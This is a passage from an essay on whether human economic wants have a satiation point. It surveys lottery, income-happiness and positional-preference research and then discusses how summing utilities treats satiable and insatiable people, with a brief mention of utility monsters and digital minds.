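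The question also did not limit people to what they wanted for themselves. Those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would spend it on social problems, although most planned to spend it on themselves. In their answers about values, they cared no more than everyone else about helping others, and they cared more about power, success and independence.

Still, if most people's satiation point is $10 million, that comes to $250,000 a year over 40 years. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine an enlarged economy in which 5% of output gives everyone $40,000. Giving everyone $250,000 would take about 31% of that economy's output, which is a substantial share, but three more doublings of the economy would bring it below 4%.

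### Do new wants replace the old ones?

Bain reports that economists who responded to the lottery study mostly told him he had missed the evidence for insatiable wants, and pointed to Richard Easterlin's work. Easterlin's *Income and Happiness* (2001) proposed that people at different incomes start adult life with fairly similar material aspirations, so those with more money are happier. As their incomes grow, their aspirations grow too, which undercuts the effect of the extra income on their happiness. People expect to want the same things later in life as they want now, so they expect more money to make them happier than it will.

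The evidence came from a large US study that ran from 1975 to 1991. Interviewers showed people a list of ten goods, including a second car, a vacation home, nice clothes and travel, and asked which they wanted and which they had. Easterlin interpreted the answers to mean that people wanted about two more of these goods than they owned, and that the gap stayed the same as their incomes rose. This would make them like the version of Ruth who gets her house and then wants a garden.

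Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same data. They object that Easterlin's analyses used selected parts of it, such as people of a certain age in a certain year, and that some used education in place of income although participants had reported their incomes. Using all 11,865 participants and their reported incomes, they found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average, and that about a third had none.

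Reviewers objected that ten goods can't include everything a person might want. Bain calls this a double standard, because the same list had been good enough when Easterlin used it. He has a point about consistency, but the list doesn't weaken both conclusions equally, because a short list can hide unfulfilled wants but can't create them. Someone who owns all ten goods counts as having no unfulfilled wants even if she wants a yacht, and rich people are the most likely to own all ten. So the list could make wants seem to run out as income rises even when they don't. If unfulfilled wants still persisted as income rose, that would be good evidence for insatiability.

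Other questions in the survey avoid the problem. Interviewers also asked whether people wanted a lot of money, and whether they wanted a job that paid much more than average, and only about half wanted either. This is better evidence that not everyone wants ever more, though some people may have rejected the well-paid job because they expected long hours. The share who wanted wealth also rose noticeably between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain attributes the rise to the economic policies of the period, but offers little evidence beyond the matching dates. Whatever the cause, an AI whose goal came from what Americans wanted in 1975 would have had a somewhat different goal from one built the same way in 1991.

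One journal editor, also a professor of economics, rejected the paper, saying that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation anyway. Bain takes this as a sign that textbook authors teach something they know to be false. A more charitable explanation is that economists' theorems usually need only local non-satiation. A single endless want is enough to meet that condition, and the condition is compatible with nearly everything Bain and Bongiorno found.

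### Income and feelings

A much larger literature compares how rich and poor people feel. If extra money stops improving people's lives beyond some level of income, a graph of well-being against income should flatten there.

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey in the United States in 2008 and 2009. Interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled or laughed a lot, and whether they had felt much worry or sadness. They also asked people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible.

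Daily emotions improved with the logarithm of income up to a point. People with household incomes between $90,000 and $120,000 felt no worse than people above $120,000, and Kahneman and Deaton inferred that the improvement stopped at about $75,000, the middle of the next income band down. But the ladder score, which measures how people judge their lives, rose by about 0.23 with each step between the top bands and showed no sign of levelling off. So people in the same survey look satiable if we measure yesterday's mood but not if we measure how they judge their lives.

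The famous plateau in mood hasn't held up well. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used phones to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments, "How do you feel right now?" They gave 1,725,994 answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average mood rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. The difference in average mood between households on $20,000 and $60,000 would therefore be about the same as between households on $60,000 and $180,000.

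Killingsworth attributes the earlier plateau partly to the yes-or-no questions. Well over 80% of high earners' answers were already the most positive available, so the survey couldn't detect whether they felt even better.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then re-examined the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), looked separately at the less happy and the happier people within each income band. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope against log income was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. They suggest that well-off people who are still unhappy suffer from things like bereavement,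 heartbreak and depression, which money doesn't relieve. Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness, and had correctly found that it stops falling once income is high enough.

The result depends on the income at which the curve's slope is allowed to change. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, objects that the $100,000 threshold was simply assumed. When he estimated the threshold from the same data, he found a range above about $200,000 where well-being was flat, though he thinks more research is needed before drawing definite conclusions.

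These effects are also all small. The median happiness of households on $15,000 and on $250,000 differs by about five points out of a hundred. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache.

Few of the people in such studies are rich. Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's phone sample had household incomes above $500,000, and he pooled them into one group. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, who studied millionaires, point out that the standard surveys include an even smaller share of rich people. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, for instance, 0.67% of the sample had incomes above $120,000.

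*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared the life satisfaction of 33,269 ordinary Americans with that of two wealthy groups from earlier studies. One group was 2,129 millionaires from around the world, and the other was 49 people from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. The wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, against about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000 and just above 4 for those earning about $15,000 (BNN Bloomberg, *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*, 2024). The wealthy were also significantly more satisfied than people earning over $500,000.

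Killingsworth emphasises that the gap in well-being between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. A logarithmic curve predicts something similar, so this needn't mean that money matters more at the top. On such a curve, each fivefold increase in income adds the same amount of well-being. Going from $15,000 to $75,000 is one fivefold increase, and three more would bring income to about $9.4 million a year, which is plausible for the very rich. The result is good evidence against a plateau in the low hundreds of thousands, but it doesn't suggest that anyone's well-being is linear in money.

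Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* describes contrary evidence from a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in seventeen countries, in which richer millionaires were hardly any happier than less wealthy ones. The two findings are compatible if becoming a millionaire affects happiness more than becoming a richer one does, or if people who become millionaires were more satisfied to begin with.

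Comparisons between countries have led to a similar dispute. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective well‐being and income*, found the same roughly logarithmic relationship between income and well-being across and within countries, and found no satiation point. The Economics Observatory reports that among high-income countries the relationship disappears after accounting for factors such as health and social networks. The dispute continues, and depends partly on misconceptions about growth and happiness that O’Connor (2026) addresses in *The Easterlin Paradox*.

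### Why a mood is not a preference

Nearly all of this research compares different people at one time. Kahneman and Deaton warn that their plateau doesn't mean people would be indifferent to a raise from $100,000 to $150,000. People would probably enjoy the raise for a while and then get used to it. Killingsworth doesn't claim that money causes the satisfaction of the rich. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* reports his view that money alone is unlikely to make such a large difference for most people.

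The scales are also a problem, because nobody can report more than 7 out of 7. A logarithmic curve through the rounded scores above, 4 at $15,000 and 4.6 at $100,000, reaches that maximum at around $200 million a year. Beyond that income the curve has to be flat, whatever people want. The top of Gallup's ladder is the best life a person can conceive of, so someone whose standards rise as she gets richer may stay on the same step while her life improves.

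More fundamentally, people want things other than to feel good. Viktor wants monuments to exist whether or not he ever sees them. If the AI built a billion of them in another galaxy without telling him, he would get what he wanted, but his answer to "How do you feel right now?" wouldn't change. In a survey of feelings, he would look like an ordinary man whose mood levels off at some income. Such a survey might describe Ruth quite well, because her wants concern her own life.

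Averages also hide differences between people that matter for a mixed population. Killingsworth asked participants how important money was to them. Happiness rose more than four times as steeply with log income among those who rated money's importance one standard deviation above the mean as among those who rated it one standard deviation below, so a single curve for the whole population fits neither group. He couldn't tell whether the second group didn't care about money or had tried to buy happiness and failed.

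### How fast marginal utility falls

Economists often summarise such curves by one number, the elasticity of marginal utility with respect to income (ρ), which is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. Marginal utility is then proportional to 1/R^ρ, where R is income. If ρ = 0, an extra dollar is always worth the same, as for Viktor. If ρ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and doubling someone's income halves the value to her of a further dollar.

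*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) estimated this number from six happiness surveys, which together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. At 1.26, an extra dollar is worth 42% as much to a person with twice the income, and 5.5% as much to a person with ten times the income.

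Whether the elasticity is above 1 decides whether the curve has a ceiling. Suppose a person's income is multiplied by n, and add up the marginal utility of every dollar along the way. Measured in units of what doubling her income would be worth if no dollar were worth less than the first, the total gain is

(1 − n^(1−ρ)) / (ρ − 1), or ln n if ρ = 1.

If ρ is greater than 1, the exponent 1 − ρ is negative, so n^(1−ρ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the gain never exceeds 1/(ρ − 1). If ρ is less than 1, n^(1−ρ) grows without limit, and so does the gain. If ρ is exactly 1, the gain is the logarithm of n, which also grows without limit, but very slowly.

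When there is a ceiling, n^(1−ρ) is the fraction of the distance to it that remains after income grows n-fold. If ρ is 1.26 and income rises a thousandfold, say from $50,000 a year to $50 million, that fraction is 1,000^(−0.26), or about 17%. At the ends of the range that Layard and his co-authors found, it is 27% (for 1.19) or 10% (for 1.34). At any of these values, a person never reaches a satiation point, and at 1.26 income must rise nearly fifty-millionfold before only 1% of the distance remains.

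The table compares this elasticity with others, using the units above. The last column assumes that ten billion times a person's present income is available, and shows how much of that she would need to get 90% of the gain from having all of it.

| Elasticity | Gain if income triples | Gain if it rises 1,000-fold | Gain if it rises 10¹⁰-fold | Ceiling | Share needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
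| 0 (linear) | 2 | 999 | 10¹⁰ | None | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | 10.0 | 90 | None | 39% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.10 | 6.9 | 23 | None | 10% |
| 1.26 | 0.96 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Less than a millionth |

The last three rows are hard to tell apart in the range where most of the data lie, and a modest error in measuring happiness could shift an estimate from one row to another. But at 10¹⁰ times today's incomes, the gain at 0.9 is more than twenty times the gain at 1.26. An estimate that is good enough for setting income tax can therefore be too imprecise to show whether people's wants have a ceiling.

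The estimates disagree about whether happiness has a ceiling as income rises. An elasticity of 1.26 implies that it does, and that a second tripling of income should add only 75% as much happiness as the first. But Killingsworth found that happiness rose with the logarithm of income at the same rate at high and low incomes, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1 and no ceiling. Among his happiest participants, happiness rose even faster than the logarithm of income above $100,000, as it would with an elasticity below 1 in that range.

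Any such estimate also assumes that equal steps on the happiness scale represent equal steps in utility. If people used the top of the scale sparingly, so that going from 8 to 9 took a much larger gain in utility than going from 4 to 5, then utility would level off less with rising income than reported happiness does. Layard and his co-authors looked for this bias, found a little, and lowered their estimate to 1.24. However, utility in Harsanyi's argument comes from preferences between gambles. Even a perfect measure of happiness would measure that utility only if people chose between gambles so as to maximise their expected happiness.

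If people's wants for themselves have anything like the curvature these surveys suggest, a small share of a very large stock would give a person much of the possible gain, whether or not those wants have a ceiling. If the stock were 10¹⁰ times her present income, a person with an elasticity of 0.9 would need only about 0.25% of it to get half the possible gain, and a person with logarithmic utility would need 0.001%. Whether wants have a ceiling makes a large difference only if everybody must get nearly everything they could have.

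### What people will pay for a gamble

Choices should be better evidence than moods, because utility functions represent choices. The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected prize. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* says that people will rarely pay more than $10 to play a version whose prizes start at $1 instead of $2, though its expected prize is also infinite. The traditional conclusion is that the value of an extra dollar falls steeply as people have more money.

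But nobody could pay the larger prizes, as the mathematician Gabriel Cramer objected in 1728. Each toss adds 50 cents to the expected prize, so if the house can pay at most about a billion dollars, the game is worth only about $16, even to someone who values every extra dollar equally. An offer of $10 is then not far from what Viktor would pay. People who doubt that the house can pay a billion should offer less, and we would learn about their trust in the house from their low bids, but hardly anything about their utility.

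Everyday choices, such as working longer hours for more pay, involve real money and sacrifices, but they have a different weakness. If Easterlin is right that people fail to foresee how their aspirations will grow, they choose more income partly because they are mistaken about what it will do for them. An AI that followed extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, would need to correct for that mistake. These choices may also reflect a wish to earn more than the neighbours, which is a different kind of want.

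### Wealth beyond imagination and beyond the data

Perhaps people ask for $10 million because they can't think what they would do with more. Their answers also reflect what money can buy now. No lottery prize would buy two hundred more years of good health, because nobody sells them. If somebody did, at $1 billion each, many people who said $10 million might ask for more. So we can't treat a sum that people named in 2022 as a fixed satiation point.

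Lack of imagination could also have the opposite effect. Someone who doesn't know what an ideal life costs may choose $100 billion because it is certain to be enough. Bain adds that social influence can change what people want, as advertisers know, and he hopes it could encourage moderation.

Higher satiation points wouldn't necessarily create a conflict over resources. If new goods raised everyone's satiation point a thousandfold, ten more doublings of the economy would be enough to meet the increase. A lasting conflict would require new wants to keep pace with the economy indefinitely, and we can't determine whether they would from the lottery or a list of ten goods from 1975.

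The amounts in question are also far larger than any in the data. The lottery's prizes span seven powers of ten, and the fortunes in Killingsworth's richest sample fall within that range. Nobody has observed a person who owns even one star, but if ten billion people shared 10²⁰ stars equally, each would get ten billion.

A faint linear want, like Ruth's slight preference for more monuments, could easily go unnoticed at the wealth levels that researchers have studied. Suppose $10 million satisfies all of a person's ordinary wants, with each dollar adding the same value, and her faint want adds one ten-billionth of that value for every dollar she has, without limit. A fortune of $200 billion would then be worth 0.0002% more to her than $10 million. No survey could detect that difference, and she might not notice it herself.

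## Wants that may have no limit

John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), predicted that within a hundred years people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off, and that the struggle for subsistence would be nearly over. He thought that only some human needs might be insatiable. Absolute needs are those we feel whatever our neighbours have, and Keynes thought people might soon satisfy these well enough to prefer putting their energies into things other than getting richer. Relative needs are those we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above other people. These may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth.

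### Rank

Bostrom makes a similar exception in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about a future where technology can provide almost anything instantly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in a blog post, *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), that even people who could turn a mountain into candy couldn't all come first in a contest.

A positional want, meaning a want to have more than others, is an odd case under the earlier definitions. Someone who wants to be the richest person in town has a satiation point, just above what the second-richest person has. But that point rises whenever the second-richest person gets richer, and if both want to be the richest, at most one can succeed. Suppose each person's utility is her resources divided by the average. The utilities of n people then always add up to n, however much they have in total. Making everyone a thousand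 times richer changes no one's utility, and no division of the resources gives a higher total utility than any other.

Viktor is easier to please in this respect, because doubling the stock doubles the monuments he can have. Two people who each want to outdo the other gain nothing when the stock doubles, and either would gain if someone destroyed the other's share. A want for rank can therefore turn into a want to harm. Pursuing rank also uses up resources. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes "expenditure arms races" over the goods whose relative consumption people care about most. If everyone builds a bigger house to get ahead, they all spend more and their ranks stay the same.

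In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway devised the usual survey question for measuring how much people care about rank. They asked people to choose between two societies with the same prices. In one, the respondent earns $50,000 and others earn $25,000. In the other, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* reports that 48% preferred the society in which they had less money but a higher rank.

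If the utility of someone who makes that choice rises linearly with her income and with her lead over the average, we can calculate how much she must care about rank. She gives up $50,000 to lower the average by $175,000, so at least 50/175, or 29%, of the value of an extra dollar to her must come from increasing her lead. In *Standing in Others' Shoes*, 61% of people chose higher rank over higher income when this threshold was 25%, 52% when it was 50%, and 43% when it was 75%.

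Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany a similar question. Only 32.8% chose €3,000 a month in a society where others get €2,000 over €4,000 in one where others get €6,000. The threshold is also 25%, yet about half as many people chose rank, perhaps partly because respondents could say they had no preference. Fewer still chose rank for leisure (25.3%) or debt (16.4%). People who said they often compare themselves with others chose rank more often for income, which suggests the question does measure a concern with relative standing. But such different results at the same threshold make it hard to say how common that concern is.

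If people care more about rank once they have satisfied their absolute needs, economic growth should make a population more positional. Skidelsky, in *How Much Is Enough*, expects richer societies to become more acquisitive for this reason. Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, tested the idea on 1,119 Americans by varying the incomes in the question. The share choosing rank was 39.7% when the highest income on offer was $2,000 a month, 42.6% at $4,000 and 45.1% at $8,000. The share rose as expected, but only by about five points when incomes quadrupled, and varying the size of people's homes had no clear effect. When she also offered a society in which everyone earned the same, a quarter of people chose it. Some people who choose the higher rank in a two-way question may therefore simply dislike being far below everyone else.

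Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, tried to estimate how strong the want is, not how many people have it. They asked 4,934 Americans to choose between societies that differed in the respondent's own income, the average income, and what others believed the respondent earned. Because people may not admit to vanity, the researchers asked them to predict the most common choice and paid them for correct predictions. On average, people would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the average by 1%. If this rate held for large changes, doubling everyone's income would be worth as much to a typical person as a 78% raise that nobody else got. So growth would still satisfy most of what people want from a higher income, without changing their rank.

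They would give up more, 0.259% of their income, to have others think they were 1% richer. Bottan and his co-authors estimate that being richer than others without their knowing matters at most a fifth as much as being seen to be richer. The desire to look rich takes fewer resources to satisfy than the desire to be rich, but an AI could satisfy it for everyone only by deceiving people about one another. These figures are averages, and some people would instead pay to make their peers richer, perhaps because richer neighbours can support better public services.

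These choices are all hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed and what respondents know, while real choices show people pursuing real income. Friedman, in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, proposes migration as a test. Someone who moves from a poor country to a rich one usually gains income but loses rank, and many people make that move. This is good evidence against the idea that rank matters more than everything else, but not against a weaker concern for rank, since migrants may still compare themselves with the people they left behind. In earlier work, Bottan and Perez-Truglia found that people are more likely to move to areas with lower average incomes.

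### Helping others

Keynes thought it would still make sense to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped making sense to pursue it for oneself. Ruth needs only one house, but a second homeless family gains as much from a house as the first did. If she cares about how the families fare, housing one gives her no reason to care less about the next. Helping twice as many families is then twice as good to her, and if each house costs the same, her preference is linear in resources.

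That argument alone doesn't make Ruth insatiable, because the number of families is limited. Giving a thousand units to each of the world's people, about eight billion in all, would take 8 × 10¹² units, less than a ten-millionth of the 10²⁰ available. Her concern for others has no limit only if she also wants to create new happy people, or to keep improving existing lives forever. On the total view in population ethics, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' well-being, every additional happy life makes the world better.

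Experiments on charity suggest that few people feel this way about numbers. In the best-known one, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. If the answers are taken literally, the first 2,000 birds are worth 4 cents each, and the next 198,000 are each worth about a thousandth as much.

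But each person saw only one of the three numbers, so nobody decided that 198,000 more birds were worth only $8. Kahneman suggests that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and name a sum that matches how the picture makes them feel. If so, the answers measure a feeling about one bird and contain almost no information about how people value large numbers of them.

Other explanations raise doubts about the experiment or the donors' motives. A donor who valued every bird equally might still be unable to spare $8,000 for 200,000 birds. Another might mainly want to have done her part for wildlife, and $80 might be enough for that. This second donor really is satiable, and her answer isn't a mistake, but she wants to give rather than to save birds.

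Suppose a donor looks at all three numbers, agrees that her answers don't fit together, and decides that every bird should count equally. That doesn't determine what a bird is worth to her. If she keeps her answer for 2,000 birds, 200,000 are worth $8,000. If she keeps her answer for 200,000, then 2,000 are worth 88 cents. Either way, her preference is now linear. An AI that corrected her answers like this would be acting for someone much more like Viktor than the woman who offered $80. It should correct them only if she would accept the change, and the experiment gives no evidence on whether she would.

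Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested intuitions about population size in nine experiments, reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). Participants thought creating new happy people was good rather than neutral. They preferred populations with more total well-being, but also ones with higher average well-being, which doesn't rise when more equally happy people are added. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the greater total became stronger. Many people therefore seem to have some open-ended concern for the number of happy lives, but this doesn't show that they would give up twice as much for twice as many.

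### Longer lives, copies and collections

Wants for oneself can be linear too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that someone could consistently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to own galaxies as collector's items, fill the sky with shrines to themselves, or have more galactic-scale art than a rival.

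Satisfying these wants takes very different amounts of resources. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to support 4 × 10²⁰ people at once at a megawatt each, which is roughly a hundred times what an average American uses. Someone who wanted to live as long as possible would therefore use only a minute fraction of one star's output at any time. She might want to store energy for when the stars have burned out, but a single star gives off enough in ten billion years to keep her alive at that rate for about 10³⁰ years. In practice, she is much easier to accommodate than someone who wants as many copies of herself as possible and could use the output of every star now.

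Collectors also differ in how much it takes to satisfy them. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. This want is extravagant, but it has a satiation point, because the collection will one day be complete. A collector of galaxies would be satiated only after owning all of the roughly 20 billion within reach, so anyone else who wants a galaxy has to compete with him.

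Bostrom notes that someone may desire improvement for its own sake, and so want more tomorrow than today (quoted in Goodreads' *Deep Utopia Quotes*). This needn't take unlimited resources. That person could have half a unit of resources today, three quarters tomorrow and seven eighths the day after, and improve every day forever without reaching one unit. But if only noticeable improvements count, say 1% a year, someone who started with one star would need all 10²⁰ reachable stars after about 4,600 years.

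### What very rich people would spend their money on

Forethought considers a hopeful argument that wealth will make people altruistic. Most people have both self-interested and altruistic preferences, and additional spending on the self-interested ones usually loses value faster, as in the quasilinear case. People spend each additional dollar where they value it most. Once AI can do all the work humans can, decision-makers could be millions or billions of times richer than people are today. So even someone with a weak preference for doing good would eventually spend nearly everything on it.

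The altruistic preference needn't be linear for this to work. Suppose that after Ruth has spent x units on herself and y on others, another unit is worth 1/x² if she spends it on herself and 1/(1,000y) if she spends it on others. She divides her resources so that these two values are equal, which means y = x²/1,000. With ten units in all, she spends 1% of them on others. With a million units, she spends 97%, although her preferences haven't changed.

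The reasoning seems right, but it supports only the conclusion that very rich people will spend at the margin on whichever of their wants fades slowest, which needn't be helping others. Self-interested wants for food and houses do fade faster than the desire to help others, but wants for some of the other things people could buy with a galaxy's resources may not.

Forethought finds little sign that very rich people are especially generous, although Bostrom told Big Think that it generally becomes easier to be generous when you are doing well. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give around $50 billion, or about 6% of that amount. Across the wider population, wealth is barely correlated with the share of spending that goes to charity, and within rich countries the correlation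 may even be negative.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 6% is a share of the $800 billion that billionaires could spend, not of what they do spend. If they spent $100 billion on themselves and reinvested the rest, a third of their actual spending would be charitable. Some of them also plan to give most of their money away later or in their wills. So the 6% figure shows that most of the money isn't yet going to either charity or their own consumption, not that their consumption is still competing successfully with altruism.

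Some billionaires may just want to keep accumulating. Keynes mocked the "purposive" man, who doesn't love his cat but only his cat's kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. His example was a tailor in a Lewis Carroll novel who always agrees to wait another year for his bill to be paid because the sum will double. Such a person never reaches a satiation point, because he never gets round to spending the money. If many billionaires want wealth for the control or rank it brings, the want that fades most slowly as they get richer isn't altruistic, and making them a million times richer might only give them more to reinvest.

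Saving also affects who owns the resources. Forethought notes that people who care as much about the future as the present tend to save more, so their share of wealth grows. At a 5% return, someone who reinvests everything will have about 120 times as much after 200 years as someone who started with the same amount and spends half the return each year. Altruists might benefit from this, but so would a patient builder of monuments. People like Viktor could therefore eventually own most of the wealth, even if they were outnumbered by people like Ruth.

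### Whether reflection makes people harder to satisfy

An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would act on what people would want after more thought, so how many people are satiable today may matter less than how many would be after reflection. There is some reason to expect reflection to make preferences more linear. People who notice that they value the second bird at a thousandth of the first may want to correct that, and Caviola's participants moved towards favouring total well-being when prompted to think. Moorhouse and MacAskill also found that few plausible moral views are easygoing.

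Reflection could also remove insatiable wants. Keynes hoped that once people no longer needed to accumulate, they would come to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Someone might likewise decide that outdoing her neighbours was never worth anything.

Long reflection could add linear wants or remove them, but these two effects are not symmetrical, because a single weak linear want is enough to make someone want most of the stars. Suppose there are ten such wants a person might end up with, and reflection gives her each one with an independent probability of 10%. She then has a 65% chance of ending up with at least one. The numbers are made up, but long reflection seems more likely to make people insatiable than satiable, unless they actively prefer to be content with a fixed amount.

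People may also refuse to act on the conclusions they would reach after more reflection. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would see no good reason to favour your partner over a stranger, and would spend the money differently. Most people would buy the present anyway. Others might accept advice only within limits, as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Ruth could follow every step of the argument that all families matter equally and still want the AI to build a house for hers. Whether she counts as satiable then depends on whether the AI acts for her as she is now or for a version of her that she doesn't want to become.

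People who do reflect may not end up agreeing, either. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill thinks he is much more likely to end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, and to stay nearer to common sense if hardly anyone would. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Reflection could therefore create conflict between two people who had hardly any before.

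## Adding up utilities when some people are insatiable

There is a short argument that nobody can add up utilities and stay neutral between people whose wants run out and people whose wants don't:

1. A sum gives resources to whoever gains most from them.
2. When there are more resources, an insatiable person could gain more from them, but a satiable person could not.
3. People's preferences don't settle how one person's gains compare with another's, so someone has to choose the scales.
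4. Therefore, whoever chooses the scales chooses who prevails.

The conclusion holds up well, but "gains most" has a narrower meaning than it seems to, and a larger stock doesn't hurt satiable people in the way one might expect.

### Dividing a stock between Ana and Ben

Ana is fully satisfied by 1% of the available resources. Each bit of that 1% is worth the same to her, and anything beyond it is worth nothing. Ben's utility is linear. Count Ana's full satisfaction as 1, and let w be what the whole stock would be worth to Ben on the same scale. If Ana gets a share a and Ben gets the rest, the total is

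min(100a, 1) + w(1 − a).

Giving Ana her 1% increases her contribution to the total by 1 and reduces Ben's by w/100. Maximizing the total therefore gives Ana the full 1% and Ben 99% if w is below 100, and gives Ben everything if w is above 100.

At w = 50, Ben stands to gain 50 times as much as Ana from the whole stock, but Ana still comes first because each unit goes to whoever gains more from it. At w = 101 she gets nothing, although satisfying her completely would only lower the total from 101 to 100.99. However large w is, satisfying Ana lowers the total by less than 1%. Most mediators would accept that loss, but a rule that maximises the total doesn't allow it.

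The total is highest when each unit goes to whoever gains more from it, so a larger stock needn't hurt Ana. Suppose she needs a thousand units, each worth 1/1,000 to her and 1/2,000 to Ben. She gets her thousand units whether the stock is a hundred thousand units or a trillion, even though Ben's possible gain is ten million times larger in the second case.

The size of the stock matters when the choice can't be divided so neatly. Suppose the AI could spend Ana's thousand units on a safer launch, to raise the chance of reaching the rest of the stock by one in a million. If the rest is about a hundred thousand units, the safer launch adds 0.00005 to Ben's expected utility, so Ana keeps her units. If the rest is about a trillion units, it adds 500, so she loses them all.

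Ana's all-or-nothing result also depends on the shape of her utility function. Suppose her utility is a/(a + k), with k chosen so that 1% of the stock takes her 90% of the way to her ceiling. Her share then falls gradually as Ben's weight w rises, from 3.2% at w = 1 to 0.2% at w = 100, and reaches zero at w = 900. If her utility is the natural logarithm of a, her share is 1/w, which shrinks as w rises but never reaches zero. People who value their first few units extremely highly are much less likely to end up with nothing when utilities are added than Ana was with her straight-line utility.

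### Utility monsters

If w is large enough, Ben is what Robert Nozick in 1974 called a utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice others make than they lose by making it. Nozick thought such a being would be a problem for utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, because their theory seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that machines could make this more than a thought experiment. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources a "super-beneficiary". A conscious digital mind might need few resources to run, think thousands of times faster than a human, or feel pleasure without boredom or satiety. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital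 life for each month of human life. If those months are equally good, maximizing the sum of utilities means giving the energy to the digital minds.

Efficiency determines who gets resources first, and insatiability determines whether they leave any for others. An efficient being that is easily satisfied gets what it wants first and leaves the rest. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars, which takes nothing from anyone else. Ben with w = 50 is insatiable but inefficient, so he gets what is left after Ana's share. Ana gets nothing only when someone else gains more from each unit than she does, right up until the stock runs out. That could be a single person or a population that keeps growing. Shulman and Bostrom cite Derek Parfit's observation that it is hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life,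 but easy to imagine millions of lives.

If we measure well-being, Ben's weight w is at least meant to be a fact about him. It isn't one if we have only his preferences, because neither they nor Harsanyi's theorem determines it. When we add up preference-based utilities, we can therefore make Ben a utility monster, or stop him from being one, just by choosing the unit for his utility.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that reserving a tiny share of resources for humans would avoid the conflict. Giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good for a total utilitarian as giving humans nothing. By ordinary human standards, it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the total stock of resources would be so large. This split seems right by common sense, but no raw sum of utilities with a high w would choose it.

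### A scale from 0 to 1

The simplest way to limit w is to give everyone the same range, by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 before adding. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) arrive at this rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* by starting from the axioms of Kenneth Arrow, who had proved that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a few reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that the collective ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that any meaningful comparison between people must violate it, because we can learn how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with other options. They weaken the condition, chiefly so that the intensity of preferences can count, and show that this is then the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

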